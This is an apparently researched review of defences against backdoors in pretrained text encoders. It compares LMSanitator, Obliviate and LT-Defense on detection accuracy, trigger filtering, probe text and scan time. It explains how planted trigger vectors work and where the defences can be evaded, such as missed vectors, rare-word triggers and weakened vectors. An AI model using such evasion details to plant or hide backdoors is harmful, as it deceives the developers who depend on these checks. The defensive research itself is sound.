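If one encoder in 1,000 is backdoored, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one clean encoder in about 1,100, for half the alarms to be real. The test is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if LMSanitator had flagged none of the 480 clean encoders, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6%.

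Running the same search again would not help much, because whatever made a clean encoder produce a false vector would still be there. A follow-up has to use different evidence, such as a search for tokens that reach the recovered vector or a comparison with the clean original. If it confirmed 90% of the real alarms and only 5% of the false ones, real alarms would rise from 1.5% of all alarms to about 21% of the confirmed ones.

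### Collecting all the vectors

A defender can still use a backdoored encoder if they filter out triggered text. For that they need every planted vector, so LMSanitator runs again with 1,000 loops. Wei and colleagues tested this longer search on 42 encoders covering 12 architectures (10 encoders with BToP, 8 with NeuBA, 12 with POR and 12 with POR-NER). Each encoder had six planted vectors, and the search found 239 of the 252 (94.8%). The 20-loop runs in the comparison with PICCOLO had found fewer than half of the planted vectors.

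A defender can't tell when the list is complete, because they don't know how many vectors the attacker planted. The researchers suggest stopping after 200 consecutive loops without a new vector. With this rule, they would have found 228 vectors, or 90.5%, in their experiments.

They used looser thresholds on RoBERTa-base for this search than for detection, which makes sense once the defender is confident there are vectors to find. If the original alarm was false, the looser search will mostly collect more false candidates.

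Wei and colleagues also tried LMSanitator on two backdoored models that NeuBA's developers had put on Hugging Face. The triggers in the RoBERTa model include word fragments such as "practition", and those in the BERT model are mathematical symbols such as "≡" and "∈". After 1,000 loops, LMSanitator found all six vectors in the RoBERTa model and five of six in the BERT model. This is useful evidence because other researchers made the models and chose the triggers. It does not measure detection accuracy, since both models were known to be backdoored. Finding a vector also does not mean that its trigger works well. Shen and colleagues tested a published NeuBA model and found that most of its triggers usually failed.

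### Vectors nobody planted

The longer search also returned the unintended vectors that combine planted ones, like the vector for "qt" and "pt" together.

Such a combination could be the average of the block patterns (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1, −1), which is (+1, 0, 0, −1). It keeps its full size in the blocks where the planted vectors agree and is close to zero where they disagree. Six planted vectors form 15 pairs, so an encoder could have more combinations than planted vectors. A defender therefore shouldn't take the number of recovered vectors as the number of triggers.

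These extra vectors don't make the verdict on the encoder wrong, since they exist only because the attacker planted others. But they make it harder to test whether a recovered vector is genuine. A defender who expected every coordinate to be near +1 or −1 would discard these combinations, although each is evidence of a backdoor.

### Matching signs at run time

Once the defender has the list, LMSanitator monitors the encoder's output on each incoming text. It compares only the signs of the output's coordinates with those of the listed vectors, because a backdoored encoder's output matches the attacker's target vector in sign but not exactly in value. Wei and colleagues found that the signs still matched after prompt-tuning.

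The monitor first turns each stored vector into a list of plus and minus signs. For an output F of length d it then computes

N_match = number of coordinates n where sign(F_n) = sign(PV_n)

where PV is a stored vector. If N_match exceeds 0.8d for any stored vector, the monitor treats the text as triggered. That means at least 615 matching signs out of 768 for a base-sized encoder and 820 out of 1,024 for a large one.

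Wei and colleagues calculate that if a clean text matched each sign independently with probability 0.5, its chance of exceeding the threshold would be about 10⁻⁶⁶ for a base-sized encoder. Real coordinates are not independent, so this number shouldn't be taken literally. They report that clean texts usually matched less than 70% of the signs, a much looser limit than independent matching would give. Triggered texts usually matched more than 90%, so the threshold lies between the two. In the four cases they plotted, the monitor flagged no clean text.

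The list of vectors has to be complete because of the threshold. Two orthogonal block vectors agree in exactly half their signs, and two opposite ones agree in none. If the defender has missed a vector, text with its trigger matches the vectors on the list no better than clean text does, so the monitor lets it through.

A text with two triggers can cause a similar problem. If the output is an even mixture of two orthogonal vectors, its signs match each vector's in the half of the coordinates where the two agree and, by chance, in about half of the rest, where they nearly cancel. The total is about 75%, just below the threshold. So the combined vectors belong on the defender's list too, although they help only if the near-zero coordinates keep the same signs from one text to the next. The published tests don't cover this case because they insert one trigger at a time.

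When the monitor flags a text, LMSanitator looks for the trigger by deletion.

1. Remove one word, run the encoder again and check the signs.
2. If the text no longer matches any stored vector, classify what remains.
3. Otherwise put the word back and try the next one.
4. If no single word works, remove two neighbouring words at a time, then three, up to a set maximum.

The result is a normal classification of the cleaned text instead of a rejected input.

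### How far removal lowers the attack success rate

Wei and colleagues measured this on 72 combinations of attack, encoder and task. The table groups the combinations by how often the attack still succeeded with the monitor in place, and gives the number in each group.

| Attack | Combinations | Below 1% | Below 5% | Above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 24 | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| POR | 24 | 15 | 20 | 1 |
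| NeuBA | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 72 | 40 | 50 | 5 |

NeuBA is again the hardest attack to stop, with 37.13% of attacks still succeeding on restaurant reviews with BERT-base. The researchers suspect that clean sentences already map to a planted vector in these encoders, and that adding a trigger then produces an output that is not on the list. They also say that the defence works better with P-tuning than with P-tuning v2 because P-tuning adds fewer parameters. But the difference could also come from the choice of attack, since in these 72 combinations BToP was tested only with P-tuning, and NeuBA and POR only with P-tuning v2.

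In named entity recognition, the monitor almost eliminated the attack on CoNLL04 but protected BERT much less on OntoNotes, a larger dataset. On OntoNotes, a trigger lowered BERT-large's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by 85.57 points without the monitor and by 61.51 points with it.

The monitor does better than the word-deletion filter that Xu and colleagues tried. Across four cases, LMSanitator changed clean accuracy by an average of 0.075 points, while the filter lowered it by 2.2 points. For the POR attack on RoBERTa-base and the RTE inference task, LMSanitator cut the attack success rate from 99.0% to 8.4%, while the filter cut it to 36.1%.

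Before testing the monitor, Wei and colleagues added every planted vector that the search had missed, so all these results show how well sign matching works with a complete list of vectors, not how well the whole pipeline works. They justify this by saying that the attacker doesn't know which vectors the defender has found. But in their threat model the attacker can query the finished system to pick a trigger that works, and those queries would also reveal a trigger that the monitor doesn't flag.

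One missed vector can leave a defender exposed to many errors, because its trigger sends every text to one label. On a balanced task, that misclassifies about half the inputs with two classes and about three quarters with four. The longer search missed 13 vectors, which could be in as few as three or as many as 13 of the 42 encoders. For the other encoders, the defender would have had the complete list without any help.

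### Checks by other researchers

Independent reruns of LMSanitator are hard to find. Xu, Fang and colleagues compared its detection accuracy with that of LT-Defense, their search-free detector. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) defend frozen encoders against the same attacks but do not run LMSanitator. They compare their method with four other defences and say that LMSanitator does not apply beyond prompt-tuning.

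That claim is too strong for detection. LMSanitator searches the encoder before anything is trained on top of it, so the verdict can't depend on how the developer later adapts the model. The monitor does depend on this, because it works only if the output stays near the planted vector. In a RoBERTa model with adapters (small trainable layers placed between the frozen ones), Kim and colleagues found that the output was highly similar to the planted vector in the upper layers. Sign matching might therefore work there too, though nobody appears to have tested it. The comparison would also have been easy in one of their own settings, prefix-tuning, which adds trainable vectors at every layer, as P-tuning v2 does.

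Obliviate adds two terms to the training loss while the developer trains the small added layers on the task. One increases the size of those layers' weights, so that the layers have more influence relative to the poisoned encoder. The other penalizes large attention scores, because triggers attract unusually high attention. Obliviate does not try to determine whether the encoder is backdoored.

The results are roughly comparable with those of Wei and colleagues, because both teams used RoBERTa-base, the same six triggers and 6,000 training examples from AG News, and both counted an attack as successful if any trigger worked.

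| Attack on AG News | Wei and colleagues: before | With LMSanitator | Kim and colleagues: before | With Obliviate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 98.10% | 2.92% | 100% | 1.97% |
| NeuBA | 99.91% | 5.42% | 99.95% | 2.68% |

The similar starting figures independently confirm that these attacks survive when the encoder stays frozen. Obliviate's defended figures are slightly better than LMSanitator's, even though LMSanitator had the complete list of vectors. Obliviate is less dependable in other settings. On BERT with LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weight matrices, POR still succeeded against it 55.83% of the time on film reviews.

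Kim and colleagues also tested two attacks, BadPre and UOR, that LMSanitator's evaluation leaves out, so the detection figures don't cover them. BadPre has no target vector. UOR learns the triggered outputs during training instead of fixing them in advance, and pushes them away from the region of the correct label. LMSanitator might find UOR's outputs if each trigger still produces one consistent vector.

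A method like Obliviate is most useful when alarms are usually false, because a developer can apply it without first determining whether the encoder is backdoored. On clean encoders, it lowered accuracy on film reviews by 0.11 to 1.31 points.

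## Probe text and compute: what a scan consumes

Every search described so far inserts something into clean sentences and reads the encoder's outputs thousands of times, so it needs both text and GPU time. Text is easy to get, but badly chosen sentences can make the losses meaningless. Scanning a single encoder takes minutes, but scanning a whole repository takes far longer.

### What the probe sentences have to do

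The probe corpus is the set of clean sentences that a scan inserts its candidates into. These sentences have to vary, because agreement between outputs means little if the outputs were already close before insertion. Two thousand product descriptions from one catalogue might already produce outputs similar enough to pass LMSanitator's diversity filter. A soft prompt that merely shifted all those outputs would then be counted as finding a planted vector. Using sentences on many subjects reduces this risk. Shuffling them also helps, because neighbouring sentences in a corpus of articles share a subject and could otherwise end up in the same batch.

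To scan the MASK output, the defender must also put a blank in each sentence. If every sentence gets the same template, the outputs at the blank probably start out more alike than the sentences are.

The corpus should also be free of triggers, though a few do little harm. Suppose a share q of the probe sentences already contains the trigger. The encoder's output for these sentences is near the target vector with or without the soft prompt, so they add almost nothing to the distance loss, and the loss at a perfect solution is multiplied by 1 − q. If that loss would otherwise be −1 and the threshold is −0.5, as for RoBERTa-base, the search can still succeed until half the sentences contain the trigger.

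LMSanitator measures agreement within each batch, so a partial batch can affect the result. With 2,000 sentences and a batch size of 32, there are 62 full batches and one batch of 16. Entropy over 16 values is at most ln 16, about 2.77, so the last batch can never reach the diversity threshold of −3.446, which requires an entropy of at least 3.446. An implementation that tested only this batch would reject every candidate. Averaging over all 63 batches would leave a margin of 0.009, compared with 0.020 for full batches alone. Using 1,984 or 2,016 sentences, both multiples of 32, avoids the problem.

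### How much text each method uses

| Method | Probe text | Amount | Class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | clean samples from the classifier's task | 20 per class | needed |
| T-Miner | random word sequences | no clean sentences | needed |
| LMSanitator | WikiText | 2,000 sentences | not needed |
| AMDET | prompts for image generators | 4,000 prompts | not needed |
| LT-Defense | WikiText | 500 sentences | not needed |

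The amounts of text differ partly because DBS's search is more constrained than LMSanitator's. DBS must end with real tokens, which it can't finely adjust to fit individual sentences. LMSanitator adjusts 5,376 free parameters on a base-sized encoder, so with 20 sentences it might find a soft prompt that works only on those 20. A larger corpus should make this less likely.

*Assimilation Matters*, which introduces AMDET, is the only paper to test a range of corpora for a search without labels. When it increased the number of prompts on CLIP from 2,000 to 5,000, recall stayed between 96.7% and 99.3%, while precision rose from 73.1% to 78.4%. If half the encoders were clean, the false alarm rate fell from about 36% to 27%, so the extra text mainly kept clean encoders from being flagged.

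The researchers also compared prompts from DiffusionDB (a public collection), image captions from COCO and text written by ChatGPT. Recall was above 92% with all three. DiffusionDB gave the recovered target vector closest to the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 against about 0.70 for the others. The researchers attribute this to its longer and more complex descriptions. Synthetic text is therefore good enough for deciding whether a CLIP encoder has a backdoor, but may be worse for recovering the target vector.

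Random text is the easiest probe text to obtain and is unlikely to contain many triggers. In 2,000 random sequences of 20 tokens, each token in BERT's vocabulary would appear only 1.3 times on average. But T-Miner, the method that uses random text, did barely better than guessing on transformer classifiers, so its results are no evidence that random text would work on an encoder.

### Triggers that are common words

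An attacker who knows which words are common in the probe text could use one as the trigger. Clean sentences would then already contain the trigger, so the distance loss could not fall much. Wei and colleagues tested this by sorting the words in their probe text into three frequency groups and drawing POR triggers from each. They made 30 backdoored encoders for each combination of frequency group and architecture. The table shows the share that LMSanitator detected.

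| Encoder | Rare (below 0.0001) | Moderate (0.0001 to 0.001) | Frequent (above 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BERT-base | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Common words did not help the attacker. Detection dropped sharply only for rare words on RoBERTa-large, where LMSanitator caught 23 of 30 encoders, compared with 28 of 30 in each of the other groups. A difference of at least five encoders in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time, so the effect is uncertain.

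Wei and colleagues conjecture that rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space. The soft prompt starts from the embeddings of ordinary tokens, so it would have to move further to reach a rare one. The published rule for choosing starting points fits this conjecture, since it starts 30 loops from tokens numbered between 0 and 2,036. RoBERTa numbers its 50,265 tokens roughly from most to least frequent, so a standard scan never starts among the rare ones. Spreading the 30 starts across the vocabulary would test the conjecture without adding compute.

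The number of planted vectors may matter too. The rare-word column is identical to the results for encoders with one planted vector and a single-word trigger. If every encoder in this test had one vector, the RoBERTa-large figures imply that each loop succeeded about 4.7% of the time for rare-word triggers and 8.6% of the time for the other triggers. A defender would then need about 56 loops, instead of 30, to detect 93% of the encoders with rare-word triggers.

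The test also put fewer triggers into the probe text than the group names suggest. Wei and colleagues could not get the attack to converge on single frequent words, so they combined them into phrases, which are usually uncommon even when their words are common. A word at the top of the moderate group, with a frequency of 0.001, appears in about 2.5% of 25-word sentences, so by the calculation above it would weaken the distance loss by only 2.5%. The makers of POR planted "the" as a trigger, and scanning an encoder like that would be a harder test.

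Wei and colleagues used the same corpus throughout, so the effects of its domain, language and size on LMSanitator remain untested. All twelve encoders they searched were English models. The domain was favourable, because POR and BToP also trained on WikiText, though on different sentences. When Wei and colleagues inserted a POR trigger into 200 film reviews, the outputs gathered at one point, and distances between outputs also shrank on six classification datasets. This is some evidence that the backdoor carries over to other text, but it doesn't show that a search using such text would find it as often.

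### Counting the steps

The compute for a scan is roughly the number of optimization steps multiplied by the time per step:

steps = loops × epochs per loop × batches per epoch × labels × outputs

Here "labels" is 1 for a label-free search, and "outputs" is 3 if the defender scans CLS, MASK and the ordinary tokens.

When LMSanitator scans BERT-base, each epoch has 63 batches. A loop that fails to converge stops after two epochs (126 steps), and one that converges runs for four (252 steps), so thirty loops take between 3,780 and 7,560 steps. Wei and colleagues measured 7 minutes and 3 seconds for all thirty loops on one RTX 3090, or about 14 seconds per loop and between 0.06 and 0.11 seconds per step.

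A defender who scans all three outputs needs about 21 minutes. Storing the auxiliary model's outputs removes one of the two forward passes in each step, which saves about a quarter of the time if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass.

A smaller corpus also shortens the scan, but only because the soft prompt gets fewer updates. With 1,000 sentences, a loop would take half as long, and the soft prompt would get half as many updates before the check after two epochs. A defender can use fewer sentences and keep the number of updates constant by going through the sentences more often.

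### Times for twelve encoders

Wei and colleagues timed the 30-loop detection scan and the 1,000-loop search for all the planted vectors on POR backdoors, using one RTX 3090 at a time.

| Encoder | 30 loops | Seconds per loop | 1,000 loops | Seconds per loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 5 min 52 s | 12 | 3 h 40 min | 13 |
| ALBERT-base | 6 min 6 s | 12 | 3 h 52 min | 14 |
| ERNIE-2.0-base | 6 min 18 s | 13 | 3 h 42 min | 13 |
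| BERT-base | 7 min 3 s | 14 | 3 h 25 min | 12 |
| DeBERTa-base | 8 min 47 s | 18 | 5 h 31 min | 20 |
| XLNet-base | 16 min 45 s | 34 | 9 h 18 min | 33 |
| DeBERTa-large | 15 min 1 s | 30 | 13 h 54 min | 50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 15 min 51 s | 32 | 11 h 12 min | 40 |
| BERT-large | 16 min 3 s | 32 | 13 h 40 min | 49 |
| ALBERT-large | 16 min 4 s | 32 | 9 h 18 min | 33 |
| ERNIE-2.0-large | 16 min 30 s | 33 | 9 h 51 min | 35 |
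| XLNet-large | 43 min 51 s | 88 | 24 h 22 min | 88 |

Scanning a large encoder usually takes two to three times as long as scanning a base one, which Wei and colleagues attribute to large encoders having 24 attention layers instead of 12. File size is a poor guide to scan time. ALBERT-large takes up only 68 MB on disk because its layers share one set of weights, but a scan still runs through every layer, so it takes as long as a scan of BERT-large, which takes up 1.3 GB.

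The time also depends on how often the search converges, since a converging loop runs for twice as many epochs. On XLNet, all 20 loops converged in the earlier comparison with PICCOLO, so nearly every loop probably runs to the end, and the time per loop hardly changes between the short and long searches. On BERT-large, a loop took about 50% longer in the long search, which starts from a higher learning rate than the detection scan. More loops may have converged in the long search, but Wei and colleagues did not report how many.

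### What enumerating labels adds

Shen and colleagues timed DBS on a Quadro RTX 6000. Scanning a sentiment classifier, with 200 epochs for each of its two labels, took about 200 seconds, or about half a second per epoch. At that rate, scanning a surrogate head trained on the four AG News topics would take about 400 seconds, and scanning separate heads for CLS, MASK and the ordinary tokens would take about 20 minutes. These estimates exclude the time needed to train the heads.

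The number of searches grows faster when the attacker may have targeted one source class instead of all sentences, because the defender then has to search pairs of labels. Six entity types give 30 ordered pairs, which would take 6,000 epochs at 200 epochs per pair. For named entity recognition, Shen and colleagues ran only 20 epochs per pair and continued with the two most promising pairs. If both of those ran to 200 epochs, the total would fall to 960. This shortcut can miss a backdoor whose loss falls only after the first 20 epochs.

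| Method | What it scanned | Graphics card | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | sentiment classifier | Quadro RTX 6000 | about 200 s |
| DBS | question-answering model | Quadro RTX 6000 | about 530 s |
| DBS | named-entity model | Quadro RTX 6000 | 580 to 599 s |
| Genetic algorithm | sentiment classifier | Quadro RTX 6000 | 1,666 to 1,736 s |
| T-Miner | sentiment classifier | Quadro RTX 6000 | about 3,075 s |
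| PICCOLO | BERT-base classifier | RTX 3090 | 350 s |
| LMSanitator | BERT-base encoder | RTX 3090 | 423 s |
| AMDET | text encoders of vision-language models | RTX 4090 | 336 s on average |

The methods ran on different GPUs and scanned different models, so only large differences in scan time are informative. T-Miner is about 15 times slower than DBS on the same GPU because it trains a new text generator for every model it scans. Wei and colleagues report that PICCOLO and LMSanitator take similar amounts of time, but they make the comparison only to show that LMSanitator's time is acceptable, and they don't give the number of labels PICCOLO searched.

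### Time before and after the scan

Before scanning a suspect encoder, the defender has to train LMSanitator's five shadow models and run scans to tune the thresholds. If training runs as fast as it did for Wei and colleagues' own attacks, it takes up to about two hours for RoBERTa-base and six for RoBERTa-large. The defender does this once per architecture, so it adds little compute per encoder for a repository with thousands of BERT models, but a lot for someone checking a single unusual encoder.

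Monitoring the finished system adds little time on clean text. BERT-base processed 1,000 inputs on the same RTX 3090 machine in 8.4 seconds without the monitor and 9.3 seconds with it. Across four encoders, the monitor increased the time by 7% to 20%. Running the encoder separately to check each input before classifying it would roughly double the time.

Triggered text takes longer to process because LMSanitator removes words and reruns the encoder until the output looks normal. In a 50-word text, finding a one-word trigger takes up to 50 extra runs, and finding a two-word trigger takes up to 99. At BERT-base's speed, the maximum delay is between half a second and one second per text, which an attacker could exploit to slow down a busy service.

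### Detecting a backdoor without a search

The strongest argument against searching is LT-Defense, which Xu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 (their first author is not the Xu of the BToP attack). It does not optimize anything. It runs clean sentences through the encoder once and counts signs:

1. Run 500 WikiText sentences through the encoder.
2. For each output coordinate, compute the share of sentences in which it is positive.
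3. Call the coordinate a "head feature" if that share is below 0.02 or above 0.98, meaning that its sign almost never changes.
4. Divide the number of head features by the number of coordinates. This is the head-feature rate.
5. Flag the encoder if the rate lies outside a range set for its architecture.

In one example, a clean RoBERTa-large had a rate of 0.429, or about 439 of its 1,024 coordinates, while one with a BToP backdoor had a rate of 0.807, or about 826 coordinates.

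Xu and colleagues explain the effect by analogy with classifiers trained on unbalanced data, which tend to predict the largest class. The poisoned examples act like an oversized class and pull even the outputs for clean text towards the planted vectors. If so, more coordinates should keep a constant sign, as in the example. But this does not obviously explain the BERT model released with NeuBA, whose rate of 0.075 is far below the clean range of 0.2 to 0.4. LT-Defense catches that model because it flags encoders with rates above or below the range.

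Xu and colleagues independently reran LMSanitator for their comparison. The figures below are sums over the six architectures on which they ran both methods, using an RTX 4090 and three attacks (POR, BToP and NeuBA).

| | LMSanitator | LT-Defense |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, out of 540 clean encoders | 39 | 12 |
| Missed, out of 540 backdoored encoders | 26 | 13 |
| Classified correctly | 94.0% | 97.7% |
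| Time per encoder | 179 to 603 s | 0.8 to 3.4 s |

LMSanitator's accuracy is close to the 92.8% that Wei and colleagues reported, and NeuBA again causes most of its misses (22 of 26). In the reruns, times on one machine were only a rough guide to times on another. RoBERTa-large took 951 seconds on the RTX 3090 and 316 to 417 seconds on the RTX 4090, but BERT-base only dropped from 423 seconds to between 330 and 355. Xu and colleagues list a gradient threshold of 0.05 for LMSanitator, ten times the original value. Unless that is a misprint, it changes when the learning rate drops and may have affected LMSanitator's accuracy and speed.

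LT-Defense classified 98% of 1,440 models correctly when two small generative models (OPT-125m and OPT-350m) were included. The rate settled at around 500 sentences, and the trend was similar with RTE, whose text is very different from WikiText. The probe text has been tested less for LMSanitator.

LT-Defense still needs calibration, but the defender does not have to carry out an attack. Xu and colleagues set each range using five clean encoders fine-tuned on different datasets. The accuracy figures are open to doubt because Xu and colleagues say they mainly followed Wei and colleagues' set-up, in which the clean encoders were fine-tuned for classification and the backdoored ones were not. If they did the same, part of the difference in head-feature rates may come from fine-tuning.

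The test of LT-Defense on 11 public models is reassuring on this point because it includes original releases that nobody had fine-tuned. LT-Defense classified all 11 correctly, but some margins were narrow. The limit was 0.3, and the original RoBERTa-base had a rate of 0.322 while NeuBA's published RoBERTa had 0.276, a difference of about 35 of 768 coordinates.

An attacker can lower the rate by weakening the planted vectors or by adding a training term that makes clean outputs vary more. In Xu and colleagues' tests, both changes quickly made the attack less successful.

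### What a verdict without a vector leaves out

LT-Defense returns a single number for an encoder with planted vectors. It recovers neither the vectors nor the triggers, so a defender who gets an alarm has no target for a token search. (It can predict the attacker's target when the backdoor makes a model produce particular words, but a planted vector is not a word.)

LT-Defense can filter inputs without finding the target vectors. The defender stores the outputs for 200 clean examples from the downstream task and flags an input whose output is less similar to them than they are to one another. On AG News, this cut the attack success rate to at most 1.6%, while LMSanitator left it as high as 13.2%. The filter took less than a third of a millisecond per text, while LMSanitator first needed between 1 hour 46 minutes and 9 hours 12 minutes to find the vectors. LT-Defense lowered clean accuracy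 by up to 1.7 points, compared with up to 0.6 for LMSanitator.

LT-Defense is more useful as a fast first screen than as a replacement for a search. At LMSanitator's average time in the rerun, 374 seconds per encoder, scanning 100,000 encoders would take one RTX 4090 about 432 days. LT-Defense would take a little over two days. If one encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor, LT-Defense would flag about 1,900, of which only about 5% would be backdoored. Running LMSanitator on all 1,900 would take another eight days.

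If the two methods made their errors independently, about 42% of the encoders flagged by both would be backdoored, and both would flag about 93% of all backdoored encoders. That assumption is optimistic, at least for false alarms, because eight of LT-Defense's 12 false alarms were on RoBERTa-large, where LMSanitator also raised eight.
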